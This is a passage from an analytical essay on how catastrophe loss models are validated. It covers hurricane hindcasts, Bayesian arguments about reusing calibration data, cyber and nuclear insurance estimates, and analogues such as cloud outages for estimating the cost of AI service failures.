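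Inferring winds from damage also makes the test partly circular. Suppose a wind of 50 metres per second destroyed 20 percent of the value in a town, while the damage function gives only 11 percent at that speed. A modeller who works backwards from the damage will infer a wind of about 57 metres per second, and the hindcast will match the actual loss. But when a simulated storm hits the same town with winds of 50 metres per second, the model will still give 11 percent. Florida requires modellers to use their own model's winds, which reduces this risk unless they also tuned those winds to the damage.

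Modellers can test the simulated storms more directly by checking how often they bring strong winds to a place with a long weather record. Guy Carpenter did this for Heathrow in London and found that a commercial model's wind speeds lay within the range of its scientific reference curves. This check covers only the hazard, so the damage function needs a separate test.

A modeller can reconstruct a past AI outage from the provider's report, which gives its cause and duration. To simulate outages that haven't happened, the modeller needs a general rule for how long failures last and how they spread from one firm to another. Correctly estimating the cost of the past outage doesn't test that rule.

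### Losses too rare for the record

Hindcasts mostly test how well a model estimates the size of losses from events that happened. A record of ordinary length contains very little evidence about how often larger losses occur.

Suppose fifty years pass without a loss above some amount. If such a loss happens once in 200 years on average, the probability of those fifty quiet years is:

*(1 − 1/200)⁵⁰ = 0.78*

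If it happens once in 50 years on average, the probability is:

*(1 − 1/50)⁵⁰ = 0.36*

The likelihood ratio is 0.78 divided by 0.36, or about 2.1. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower rate a probability of about 68 percent. That change is small given how much the rate affects the estimated loss. A $10 billion loss adds $50 million to the average annual loss at the lower rate and $200 million at the higher one.

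It would take about 150 years without a loss to favour the lower rate by a factor of ten. A single loss during the fifty years would also be weak evidence, favouring the higher rate by a factor of only 1.9. These figures assume that the rate stays constant and that the years are independent, which makes the record look more informative than it is.

Two models could agree closely on every loss in a fifty-year record and still differ fourfold in how often they predict anything worse. An excellent fit to that record is therefore weak evidence that a model's estimate of the 200-year loss is accurate, though insurers' capital often depends on that estimate.

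### Changed conditions and chosen events

A model that matched past losses may fail because the world has changed. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models whose predictions other scientists checked years later. None predicted accurately, and several relied on short records that didn't include the full range of natural conditions. In studies of this kind, models usually failed because they misrepresented the underground system or because of a later change that nobody had expected. Oreskes and colleagues add that a small error in the inputs may have no visible effect over the period on record but grow large over a longer one.

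Steele and Werndl describe the problem in terms of likelihoods. Past data can help choose between two predictions only if the predictions imply different pasts. If either future could have followed equally well from the same past, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data can't help with the choice. In that case, neither a closer fit nor setting aside some of the past data as a test helps. Scientists disagree about how far this applies to the climate. It probably applies more strongly to AI than to hurricanes, because AI changes much faster.

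The choice of test events can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model has no skill but has a 30 percent chance of coming within 25 percent of the actual loss for any given storm. If the modeller tests it on ten storms, there is about a 62 percent chance of at least three good matches. A brochure could show only those three with accurate figures, but they would not be evidence that the model works.

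Selection can also happen without any intention to mislead. Modellers prefer storms with good data, and they look harder for faults in the data when the model misses than when it matches. Eberenz and colleagues, for example, removed their worst mismatches. Oreskes and colleagues quote one group of scientists whose first step in validating a model was to develop a strategy for demonstrating that it complied with regulations. Florida's commission limits selection by naming the storms that modellers must include. Modellers could achieve much the same by naming their test events before running the model.

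### Using the same data twice

Many scientists hold that data used to tune a model can't also count as evidence for it. *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) quotes the United Nations' climate panel as saying that modellers cannot evaluate a model on quantities they have tuned, and that closely related quantities provide only weak tests.

A model should be tested on fresh data because a modeller with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any past record, even with a bad model. Johnson repeats an old joke that four free parameters are enough to model an elephant and a fifth will make it wiggle its trunk. Even one parameter can guarantee some matches, as it did when Eberenz and colleagues fitted theirs to regional totals.

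The philosopher John Worrall gives a narrower version of the argument. Suppose scientists already accept a general theory and use some data to fill in its details. Worrall agrees that the data strongly support the detailed version over other versions of the same theory, but denies that the data support the general theory. In a hurricane model, for example, insurance claims might show which wind speed destroys half of a building's value without showing that the damage curve has the right shape.

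Steele and Werndl disagree. They take a Bayesian view, on which people start with probabilities for competing hypotheses and revise them according to how probable each hypothesis made the evidence. Their example compares a family of straight lines with a family of quadratic curves:

*straight lines: y = a × t + b*

*quadratics: y = a × t² + b*

Both *a* and *b* can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each family has 16 members. Measurements scatter around the true line or curve with a known random error. To find how well a family explains the data, one averages the probability of the data under each member, weighting each member by how plausible it was beforehand.

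Suppose the measurements are 3, 5 and 7 at times 1, 2 and 3, the standard deviation of the error is 1, and all members of a family are equally plausible at the start. The line y = 2t + 1 passes through all three points. If the truth is a straight line, the data raise the probability of this one from 6 percent to about 57 percent, so they calibrate the straight-line model. The data are also about 250 times more probable on average under the straight lines than under the quadratics, so they support the straight-line family over the quadratic one. Both results come from a single calculation that uses each measurement once.

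Worrall responds to cases like this by arguing that only some of the data fix the parameters, and the rest confirm the model. For example, two points determine a line, and a third tests it. Steele and Werndl answer that fitting the line to only two points wastes information, because all three help to locate it when measurements contain errors.

They also describe another way one set of data can serve both purposes. Two families of models may fit equally well on average, while the best-fitting members of one are more plausible than those of the other. If one hurricane model matches past claims with a damage curve that engineers find reasonable, and another matches them only with an impossible curve, the first gains support over the second. By this reasoning, a fitted value of 190.5 metres per second should lower confidence in the model that fits only with that value, even though the totals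 agree.

Climate scientists already use data in this way, according to Steele and Werndl. They describe a study by Harvey and Kaufmann that compared models that included both natural and human influences on temperature to models that included only human influences. All the best-fitting versions included both. Harvey and Kaufmann also used the same temperature record to halve the range they considered likely for the cooling effect of airborne particles.

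The Bayesian argument doesn't justify counting evidence twice. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who names a rich guest as the most likely murderer because of an earring and some hair at the scene. If he then cites the earring and hair as further proof, he has counted the same evidence twice. A modeller makes the same mistake if she raises her damage function because of claims from Hurricane Irma, treats the new function as her starting point, and then presents its match with Irma as new support.

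This condition is hard to meet in practice. The calculation needs every version of the model that the modeller could have chosen, and starting probabilities that leave out the data. After a firm has spent twenty years adjusting a model to the same few hurricanes, probably nobody can say what it would have believed without them. Steele and Werndl also gave both families the same number of parameters to keep the separate question of complexity out of their example, but commercial models differ greatly in complexity. In a later paper, *Model-Selection Theory* (2015), Steele and Werndl accept that in select cases only fresh data support a model, even on a Bayesian account.

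Cross-validation is a compromise between the two positions. The modeller leaves one observation out, calibrates the model on the others, and measures how well it predicts the missing one. She repeats this for every observation and averages the errors. Fresh data have a special role because each round tests the model on an observation that was not used to calibrate it. But over all the rounds, as Steele and Werndl note, cross-validation still uses all the data for both calibration and testing.

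Cross-validation assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Insurance claims from one hurricane are not independent, because they share the same wind reconstruction and local building practices. If a modeller leaves out one house in Fort Myers but keeps its neighbours, the prediction for that house will probably be good even if the model would do badly on a new storm. Leaving out a whole storm at a time is a better test, but it reduces thousands of claims to perhaps a dozen tests. Those tests still don't measure how the model would do on a storm worse than any in the record.

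Other methods use all the data at once and apply a penalty for having done so. One of these is a version of the Akaike information criterion for small samples. Steele and Werndl give its score as:

*score = −ln(L) ÷ n + p ÷ n + p(p + 1) ÷ (n(n − p − 1))*

Here L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, n is the number of observations and p is the number of free parameters. A lower score is better. The terms after the first are the penalty, which corrects for a model's tendency to fit its own calibration data better than new data.

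For a model with three free parameters, the penalty is about 0.07 with 50 storms and 3.0 with 5 storms. To beat a model with no free parameters, the three-parameter model would have to assign each loss a probability that is, on average, about 7 percent higher with 50 storms and about 20 times as high with 5. With 4 storms, the formula divides by zero. The double use of data therefore matters mainly when there are few observations.

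Steele and Werndl are right that no rule of logic forbids using the same data to calibrate and test a model. Fresh data are still the better safeguard for catastrophe models, mainly because outsiders can check whether a storm came after a model's release but can't check what the modeller believed before seeing the claims. Each storm can serve as fresh data only once. Oreskes and colleagues describe hydrologists who tune a model on half of their data and test it on the other half. The model usually does poorly on the test, so the hydrologists adjust it further, and the second half of the data becomes part of the calibration.

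### Partial confirmation

Oreskes and colleagues go further and argue that no amount of data can establish the truth of a model of a natural system. They call a system closed if every component is known to be correct. A mathematical proof is closed because its symbols have fixed meanings. A groundwater model is open because its builders know the properties of the rock only at a few boreholes, average over details smaller than a grid cell, and use measurements that rest on assumptions about the instruments.

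Matching past losses doesn't prove that a model is good. A good model would match them, but other models would too. Similarly, if someone says that she will stay at home when it rains, a visitor who finds her at home can't conclude that it is raining, because she may have stayed in to finish a paper.

Oreskes and colleagues think observations can still confirm a model, but only partially and to varying degrees. The more observations agree with a model, and the more varied they are, the more likely it is that the ideas behind the model are sound. Their examples come from hydrology and geochemistry, but they expect the same to hold for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. They think models are most useful for showing which data to collect next and for challenging existing ideas.

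Bredehoeft and Konikow want groundwater scientists to stop using the word "validated", because the public will take it to mean "correct" whatever caveats come with it. Oreskes and colleagues also object to the word and prefer to describe a model's fit as excellent, good, fair or poor, since those words prompt people to ask what the standard is.

The argument refutes claims of certainty. But it applies equally to a model that has matched one storm and a model that has matched fifty, so it doesn't help an insurer decide how far to rely on each.

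### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Parker (2020) replies in *Model Evaluation* that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than try to confirm the model itself. They already know that the model is false in many details, because its builders deliberately simplified. On her main definition, a model is adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a given way and in given circumstances are very likely to achieve it.

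Her example is a storm surge model that forecasters use to predict whether the sea will exceed a dangerous level at certain places within 48 hours. The model might do this reliably and still be useless for predicting damage in 2080. Whether a model is adequate also depends on who uses it and how. A model that works well with good data on the storm's position may fail when a forecaster has only poor data.

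On this view, errors that cancel are less worrying if they cancel reliably. Both models of the AI outage could be adequate for estimating the cost of another failure like the last one, though at most one can be adequate for estimating the cost to 100,000 firms. An insurer whose largest possible loss is similar to losses from past outages could use either model, but a government worried about a much larger failure would have to find out which, if either, is adequate.

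Climate scientists have judged models in this way. They excluded some models in a recent international collection, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables, according to the conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022).

Oreskes and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of this reply. Scientists working on a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had said that their models only needed to be adequate for showing compliance with federal rules. Oreskes and colleagues answered that this left open whether the rules were adequate. The same question arises for hurricane models. Florida's commission decides whether a model is good enough for setting insurance rates, but a model it accepts may not be good enough for deciding where to build a hospital.

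Another difficulty is that the people who produce data often aren't the ones who use them. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiology that this separation can make adequacy for purpose a poor standard for judging processed data. Her point seems to apply to disaster databases too, since their compilers can't know every way modellers will use them.

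Parker admits that adequacy is often hard to establish. The direct way to establish it is to use the model for its purpose many times and count the successes. This works for a model of next-day wind power, which can be tested every day. Testing a model of how radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident this way would mean waiting for accidents to happen. Scientists can instead check how well the model predicts the spread of other materials in other places, but success on flat ground is weak evidence that it will work for a reactor among hills.

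Parker also discusses a model of the Rhine delta that Dutch researchers built to compare water policies up to the year 2100. Their checks included whether it correctly showed past lake levels crossing the points at which serious damage begins. They also asked experts whether its responses to changes in the dikes were plausible. The answers were favourable, and the researchers judged the model fit for its purpose, but she notes that they didn't explain why those answers were enough.

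Parker suggests that evaluators who can't tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose consider an easier purpose. A model that can't give a reliable probability for some outcome may still show that the outcome is possible. This is sensible, but a user who needs the probability still doesn't have it.

It is therefore enough for a model to be adequate for a stated purpose, provided people can test whether it is. An insurer who wants a hurricane model to estimate the average annual loss across a large portfolio can compare its estimates with decades of claims, even though she can't prove the model true. If she wants it to estimate the 200-year loss, a direct test would need several losses of that size, and ten of them would take about 2,000 years to occur.

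## How well have loss estimates fared where precedents were few?

When insurers began to cover nuclear reactors in the 1950s and cyberattacks some decades later, they had to set prices with few large losses to learn from. Events have since tested some of their estimates.

### A short list of cyber disasters

Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, published in July 2019, lists twelve attacks since 1999 that each caused an economic loss of at least $500 million. Two email worms, Sobig in 2003 and Mydoom in 2004, cost about $75 billion between them, or 63 percent of the total. The average loss was about $10 billion across all twelve attacks, but $4.4 billion across the other ten. Ten of the twelve happened before 2008, when firms depended much less on the internet.

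Only two of the attacks, both in 2017, led to substantial insurance claims. WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, caused an economic loss of about $4 billion and an insured loss of $50 million to $60 million. NotPetya, which destroyed data, caused an economic loss of about $10 billion and an insured loss of more than $3 billion. Which economic loss was larger is uncertain, since Verisk reports that some people think it was WannaCry's.

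CyberCube, a firm that sells a cyber catastrophe model, counted more than 100 events in six years that could have caused losses across many insurance policies at once. Seven of them became insurance events. The count is some evidence of how often such events happen, though it depends on which events CyberCube thinks could have caused such losses. Seven losses are too few to show how large the next one might be.

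The number of organisations affected is a poor guide to the insured loss. Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2024) gives preliminary figures for two attacks. In May 2023, criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, affecting about 2,620 organisations and costing insurers roughly $500 million. In February 2024, an attack on Change Healthcare, a US payments platform, affected about 63,000 organisations but cost insurers only about $50 million. The insured loss per organisation was about $190,000 for MOVEit and $800 for Change Healthcare, so using either figure to estimate the other attack's loss would give an error of a factor of about 240.

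### Which loss should a model match?

Insurers paid about 30 percent of the economic loss from NotPetya, but less than 2 percent of the loss from WannaCry. A modeller who knew only the insured loss from WannaCry and scaled it up using the NotPetya ratio would estimate an economic loss of at most $200 million, a twentieth of Verisk's figure. Applying the WannaCry ratio to the insured loss from NotPetya would give at least $200 billion, which is twenty times too high.

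The ratios differ partly because NotPetya hit larger companies, whose property insurance covered lost business. Verisk says two policyholders accounted for more than 80 percent of the insured loss. Without them, insurers would have paid less than about $600 million, which Verisk compares to the cost of a bad hailstorm in one US state. About 85 percent of the insured loss came from property policies that were not written with cyberattacks in mind, a kind of cover insurers call "silent cyber".

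A modeller therefore has several possible calibration targets for the same attack. The target is $10 billion for the cost to the economy, about $3 billion for the cost to all insurers, and at most about $450 million for the cost under policies that explicitly cover cyberattacks. If she chose the wrong target, her estimate could be off by a factor of 22 even if her model were otherwise perfect.

The loss figures used for calibration can also change for years after an event. FedEx first disclosed a loss of $300 million from NotPetya, but Verisk later put it at about $1 billion. Verisk estimated that the insured loss from NotPetya would rise by more than 30 percent if insurers had to cover FedEx's whole loss. FedEx shareholders sued the company over the attack two years after it happened, and the drug company Merck settled with insurers over a $1.4 billion NotPetya claim only around January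 2024. A model calibrated in 2018 and one calibrated in 2024 could therefore be fitted to different totals for the same event.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that cyber insurers had successfully priced in large incidents. The main evidence is their loss ratio (claims divided by premiums), which was only 32.4 percent in 2017, despite both attacks. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 percent. But most of the NotPetya claims fell on property policies, so they hardly affected the loss ratio for cyber insurance. Trout also acknowledges that exclusions and limits on cover helped to keep the business profitable. Insurers can use these to make money without knowing how large the worst losses would be.

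### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. There was no attack, but one supplier's mistake stopped work at many firms on the same day, much as in the example of the failed AI service.

Six days later, CyberCube estimated the worldwide insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion. According to its own catastrophe model, insurers should expect a loss of that size once every two to six years. CyberCube could already see how widespread the outage was, so the estimate did not test whether its model could predict such an event. According to Guy Carpenter, the leading commercial models did not yet offer much for accidental failures of this kind.

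CyberCube also said that the outage could be the largest single loss in 20 years of "affirmative" cyber insurance, meaning policies that explicitly cover cyber losses. Market growth probably reconciles this with its frequency estimate. If a $1.5 billion loss happened once every six years on average, the chance of going 20 years without one would be only about 2.6 percent. But cyber premiums among Guy Carpenter's clients grew by 23 percent a year from 2014, which would be roughly an eightfold increase in a decade, so the same outage in 2014 would have cost insurers far less. Checking CyberCube's exceedance curve against those 20 years would therefore require normalising the losses first, as modellers do for hurricanes.

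Later evidence suggests the outage was less costly than insurers first feared. Guy Carpenter reports that 90 percent of the affected systems were working again within 12 hours. Cyber policies usually pay for lost business only if the interruption lasts longer than a waiting period, typically 10 to 12 hours in the experience of the insurer Beazley. US cyber insurance rates fell by an average of 5 percent in the last quarter of 2024, according to NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025). This is consistent with modest losses, although rates also depend on competition.

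There seems to be no published total of what insurers finally paid. Trout puts the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, but that range comes from CyberCube's estimate, so it doesn't confirm that estimate. Even a final total within the range would only weakly support the estimate, because the top of the range is almost four times the bottom.

*Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024) explains how to adapt another model to the outage. Beazley, the broker Gallagher Re and the reinsurer Munich Re built this model for three extreme malware attacks. It contains 20,000 fictional policyholders that roughly represent the cyber insurance market. For each one, it multiplies the cost of a successful attack by the chance that the attack succeeds. That chance depends on four stages: getting into a system, gaining control of it, spreading through the network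 and doing damage.

The CrowdStrike update crashed a computer without passing through the later stages. Georgiou therefore suggests setting the last three stages to 100 percent and using the first to represent the share of firms hit. The user can start the outage in the Asia-Pacific region, where it was daytime, and reduce its reach in regions that had more time to respond. The user must also choose how long firms were out of action.

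Georgiou doesn't report a loss for the outage. The instructions are meant to help users find parameters that reproduce their own estimate or someone else's, so users calibrate the model to an estimate rather than a known loss. A user who adjusted the model until it gave $1 billion would have no new evidence that CyberCube's range was right.

The model also leaves out waiting periods. Georgiou says this makes little difference for the extreme attacks the model was built for, because most of those outages would outlast the waiting period. It could make a large difference for the CrowdStrike outage. Suppose the update hit 1,000 insured firms, and 90 percent of them recovered within a 12-hour waiting period. Only 100 firms could then claim for lost business, but the model would count the interruption at all 1,000, except where a firm's loss fell below its deductible. The total would be too high,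 though by less than a factor of ten because the other 900 outages were short.

### Three models and one portfolio

Guy Carpenter ran three commercial models on the same portfolio, which it built from 8.5 million actual cyber policies and scaled up to represent the worldwide market. It also adjusted the settings to make the models as comparable as possible. The table gives each model's estimates of insured losses at two points on the exceedance curve.

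| Model | 1-in-50-year loss ($ billion) | 1-in-200-year loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| Guidewire Cyence | 9.3 | 24.1 |
| Moody's | 6.7 | 20.1 |

The highest estimate is 3.7 times the lowest for the 1-in-50-year loss and 2.3 times the lowest for the 1-in-200-year loss. The differences are larger in some regions. For Asia-Pacific, CyberCube's 1-in-50-year loss is 5.6 times Cyence's.

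The estimates in the table also differ on frequency. CyberCube's model puts a loss of about $24 billion at roughly once in 50 years, and Cyence's puts it at once in 200 years. Stephen Clark, a director at Guidewire Cyence, argues in the Guy Carpenter report that every year without a major cyber event "tells us something too". He is right, but one such year is weak evidence. As calculated earlier, even fifty years without a loss of this size are only about twice as likely under Cyence's rate as under CyberCube's.

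Some of the variation comes from the data users enter. Coalition's *The Art (and Peril) of Modeling Catastrophic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by a cyber insurer, describes tests that Gallagher Re ran on five models. When Gallagher Re changed the inputs, for example by leaving out the names of the insured firms, some models' results changed by between −55 and +35 percent. A firm's name can help a modeller find out which software and cloud services it uses.

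Most of the remaining differences between the models concern how many firms one event would hit and how often such events happen. Guy Carpenter says modellers rely heavily on expert judgement for both. The models' estimates are closest for data theft, which has happened many times, and differ more for cloud service failures, which have few precedents. CyberCube's model gives about the same losses for a catastrophic cloud failure as for a catastrophic malware attack, while Moody's gives the lowest losses for cloud failures.

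In their guide for actuaries, *Cyber risk within capital models*, Grewal and Cartagena (2024) say that the market arguably understands the severity of cyber losses fairly well, but that the frequency and scale of future events are much harder to judge. They add that the expert judgements in commercial models can be opaque, which makes it hard for an insurer to explain why its results have changed.

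A year earlier, Guy Carpenter had used older versions of the same three models and put the 1-in-200-year loss at between $15.6 billion and $33.4 billion. The range then rose to between $20.1 billion and $45.6 billion, although no cyber catastrophe had occurred in the meantime. Guy Carpenter attributes the increase to changes in the insured portfolio and to the new versions of the models.

Agreement among the three models would have been only weak evidence that they were right. Suppose each model is typically wrong by a factor of three. If their errors are independent, taking the geometric mean of the three estimates reduces the typical error to a factor of about 1.9, but if all three share the same error, the mean is still wrong by a factor of three. Cyber modellers are likely to share at least some of their error, because they learn from the same few attacks and probably read much of the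 same research and consult some of the same experts.

Georgiou finds it "somewhat reassuring" that the Beazley model gives losses of broadly the same magnitude as the extreme losses in commercial models. But its builders work at firms that already use a variety of models. They also chose parameters close to the worst they thought technically possible and didn't assign probabilities to their scenarios, so it is unclear which point on a commercial exceedance curve their results should match.

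Cyber claims support estimates of what a common kind of attack costs an individual firm, but they provide little support for estimates of how many firms a rare event would hit at once, which largely determines the size of a catastrophe. An insurer could reasonably use the three models to see which events might threaten it, but their 1-in-200-year figures differ too much for it to treat any one of them as established.

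### The nuclear insurers' estimate

Nuclear insurers appear to have done better, though the original sources support a weaker version of this claim than Trout gives. Trout says a 1992 study favoured the insurers' estimate of one serious accident in 400 reactor-years over the estimate of one in 20,000 in the Rasmussen Report, the 1975 government study mentioned earlier. Trout describes the two estimates as two orders of magnitude apart, but they differ by a factor of 50.

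The insurers' figure comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They were trying to work out how utilities could insure the cost of dismantling their nuclear plants. One of their methods was to infer the probability of an accident from existing premiums. In simplified form, the calculation is:

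*implied frequency = premium × share meant for claims ÷ payout per accident*

Suppose an insurer charges $1 million a year to cover a reactor for $200 million, and half of the premium is meant to pay claims. That implies a full payout once in 400 years ($500,000 divided by $200 million). But insurers often charge extra when they are unsure about a risk, and you can't tell how much extra from the premium alone. If half of the money set aside for claims was really a margin for uncertainty, the insurer's best guess was once in 800 years.

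Chernick and colleagues used premiums from 1981, when insurers already knew about the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. US commercial reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years in total, so an insurer could have reached a similar frequency by dividing one accident by the years of operation. The Rasmussen Report came out four years before the accident, so the comparison is between an estimate made with one precedent and an estimate made with none.

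The estimates also concern different events. Chernick and colleagues used property insurance policies to estimate how often accidents would force a plant to close permanently, while the Rasmussen figure is for core melts. A bad fire might close a plant without melting the core, so accidents that close plants could be more common than core melts even if everyone agreed on how safe the reactors were.

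The 1992 study, Taylor's *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, uses a different measure. For each equipment failure, fire or other event that could have led to core damage, the NRC's staff estimated the probability that it would have done so. The total of these probabilities was much lower in the 1980s than in the 1970s. Taylor considers this trend reliable but the absolute frequency very uncertain, partly because the analysts used generic failure rates and left out earthquakes, floods and high winds. Taylor's memorandum mentions neither the insurers nor the Rasmussen Report, so the conclusion in favour of the insurers is Trout's own.

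An earlier result from the same NRC programme further supports that verdict. An NRC notice (1982) reports an estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. The insurers' figure falls inside this range. However, the estimate is partly based on Three Mile Island and two other serious events of the 1970s, so it isn't independent of the accident that the insurers already knew about.

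The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reviewed the estimate and concluded that it was 30 times too high, according to a letter published by the NRC (1983). Dividing by 30 gives a frequency between about one in 6,600 and one in 17,700, much closer to the Rasmussen figure. But the reviewers counted the expected benefit of safety improvements made after Three Mile Island. They also added years of operation up to 1982 without adding the dangerous events from those years, which would make the frequency look too low. One in 400 may have been about right for the reactors of the 1970s but far too high once they had been improved.

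The worldwide record doesn't settle the matter either. WISE's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, an article from an anti-nuclear group, counts well-known severe accidents at five commercial reactors in nearly 15,000 reactor-years. Over that period, a frequency of one in 400 would produce about 38 accidents, and one in 20,000 would produce about 0.75. The actual count of five differs from each by a factor of about seven.

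The answer depends on what counts as an accident. WISE cites Thomas Cochran, a physicist at an environmental group, who says the frequency may be as high as one in 1,400 if core damage is defined more broadly, which would mean about 11 accidents. But three of the five reactors were at Fukushima and failed in the same disaster, so they could be counted as one accident, for a total of three. If accidents were independent and happened at a constant rate, nine or fewer would favour the Rasmussen figure over the insurers' figure, and ten or more would favour the insurers' figure. This test is only rough because neither assumption holds and the record includes foreign reactors of other designs.

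If the count is five, the insurers overestimated the frequency by a factor of about 7.5 and the Rasmussen Report underestimated it by a factor of about 6.7. Both estimates are respectable for such a new technology. An insurer would rather overestimate, because that leads to premiums that are too high rather than too low. But the record doesn't show that the insurers could judge frequency better than the engineers before either had seen an accident.

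### Frequency without damage

None of these comparisons tests an estimate of damage. A nuclear insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy, so it can set a sensible premium without knowing whether an accident would cost $10 billion or $500 billion. Trout notes that, after inflation, the US nuclear insurance pool has not substantially raised its maximum cover since 1957. Its premiums therefore contain almost no information about losses above that maximum.

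The most costly accidents are much rarer than core damage in general. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) estimates that with 388 reactors in operation, there is a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. At a constant rate, that is one such accident per roughly 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. Nuclear accidents have become less frequent but more severe, according to the same study, so an insurer who tracked only the number of accidents could wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

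### Risks that insurers overlooked

Trout concludes from these and other cases that insurers price a risk competently once they have recognised it, even if unsure of its size, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while insurers that covered lost business had not expected long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses.

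The distinction is useful for explaining past failures but hard to apply in advance. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 and had already seen attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they overlooked how large an attack could be. Trout counts cyber catastrophes among the recognised risks, but NotPetya fits both categories. Insurers had recognised that a cyberattack could hit many firms at once, yet most of the claims came under property policies that they had not intended to cover cyberattacks.

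## Which losses from outside AI can stand in for the missing record?

Cyber and nuclear insurers had at least a few past losses of the kind they were insuring. Anyone estimating the cost of a failed AI service has to rely on analogues, which are other kinds of events whose losses serve as evidence about an AI incident. Using an analogue's total loss as the estimate is risky, since even two cyberattacks can differ 240-fold in insured loss per organisation. Splitting the estimate into components and looking for a separate analogue for each is safer.

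### One component at a time

Cloud outages are the closest match for an AI service that stops working, because in both cases a firm loses something it rents from an outside supplier. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, divide the cost of an outage to one customer into stages. At first the firm bears the full daily cost. If it has a backup plan, part of that cost disappears once the plan starts. After the provider restores the service, the remaining daily cost falls steadily to zero while the firm recovers its data and restarts its programs. In simplified notation:

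*loss = c × (days before backup + r × days on backup) + c × r × recovery days ÷ 2*

Here c is the daily cost without a backup, and r is the share of that cost that remains once the backup is running. For a firm with no backup, r is 1 in the last term.

For example, a firm might lose $50,000 a day during a five-day outage. If it starts a backup after two days that cuts the daily loss to $20,000, and needs two more days to recover after the outage, it loses $180,000 in total. Without the backup it would lose $300,000. Multiplying the initial daily loss by the length of the outage would give $250,000 in both cases.

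Several of the inputs come from a 2018 report by Lloyd's. About 20 percent of firms have no backup in time, the rest take 2.1 days on average to start one, and 30 to 50 percent of the loss remains after the backup starts. Lloyd's put the cost of a day's interruption at 1/365 of annual turnover, counting only online business. Lopez and Nkameni drop that restriction because an outage can also stop physical work. A firm with a turnover of $18.25 million loses $50,000 a day under this rule. The rule is crude because some customers will buy a day later.

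The daily cost is probably the easiest component to estimate from incidents outside AI. A retailer whose orders stop loses the same sales whether the fault is in a data centre or a model. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to extrapolate much of the cost of AI incidents from other incidents in the same category, though they think the probability is harder to estimate.

Figures on backups apply less well to AI. When a data centre of the French firm OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers also lost their backups because these were in the same building. Similarly, a firm's second AI provider might run on the same cloud as its first.

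The right analogue for how a failure spreads depends on how firms get their models. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports a 2025 conference session at which the cyber analyst Matthew Berninger compared a hosted model to a shop, whose customers have to go without when it is closed, and said that downloading a model with a hidden fault is more like bringing a bug into your house. Cloud outages are therefore a reasonable analogue for hosted models. Software supply-chain failures, in which one faulty product reaches many firms, are a better one for downloaded models, because the fault remains until each firm removes it.

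According to the same session, the modelling firms CyberCube and Cyence both thought too few firms relied on AI heavily enough for it to be a single point of failure. That judgement will quickly become outdated as more firms depend on AI.

Losses also spread from the firms directly hit to their customers. In *Pirates without borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) found that this spread amplified the initial drop in profits from the NotPetya cyberattack fourfold, and that customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. This is good evidence that being able to switch suppliers limits the damage, but it doesn't show how long a firm needs to switch from one AI model to another. A firm might redirect its requests within minutes and then spend weeks checking that the new model does the work properly.

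Outages also provide no evidence about errors that go unnoticed, however many outages are on record, because people notice an outage almost at once. If an AI agent wrongly pays 100 $50 refunds a day, the loss is $10,000 if someone notices after two days and $300,000 if it takes sixty. The delay before anyone notices is the most important number in this calculation.

### Choosing the analogues

A usable analogue should cause losses in the same way as the AI incident. A cloud outage works as an analogue for a model that stops answering, but not for one that keeps giving wrong answers. For wrong answers, an analyst might do better with defective products that stayed in use until someone traced the harm to them.

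The exposure also has to be measurable. As the two rival models of the AI outage showed, a total loss is of little use unless the analyst knows how many firms suffered it and how many others could have.

A comparable loss should also involve a similar recovery. Most of the computers in the CrowdStrike outage were working again within half a day. An AI provider might withdraw a faulty model just as quickly, but its customers would still have to find and correct the work the model had already done.

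Finally, the way cases were selected can bias the estimate, because expensive failures are easier to find than cheap ones. CyberCube's seven insured cyber events, for example, came from more than 100 candidates. Averaging the seven would overstate the cost of a typical failure, because it includes only failures that turned out badly. An analyst can reduce this bias by writing a rule for which events to include, such as every outage longer than eight hours at the five largest cloud providers, and applying it before looking up any losses.

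Few events will pass all four tests for a whole AI incident, but an event that passes them for one component is still useful for that component.

### Lookalike distributions

An analyst can also borrow a whole probability distribution. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes modelling an AI component with the distribution of a comparable process until there is enough data on the component itself.

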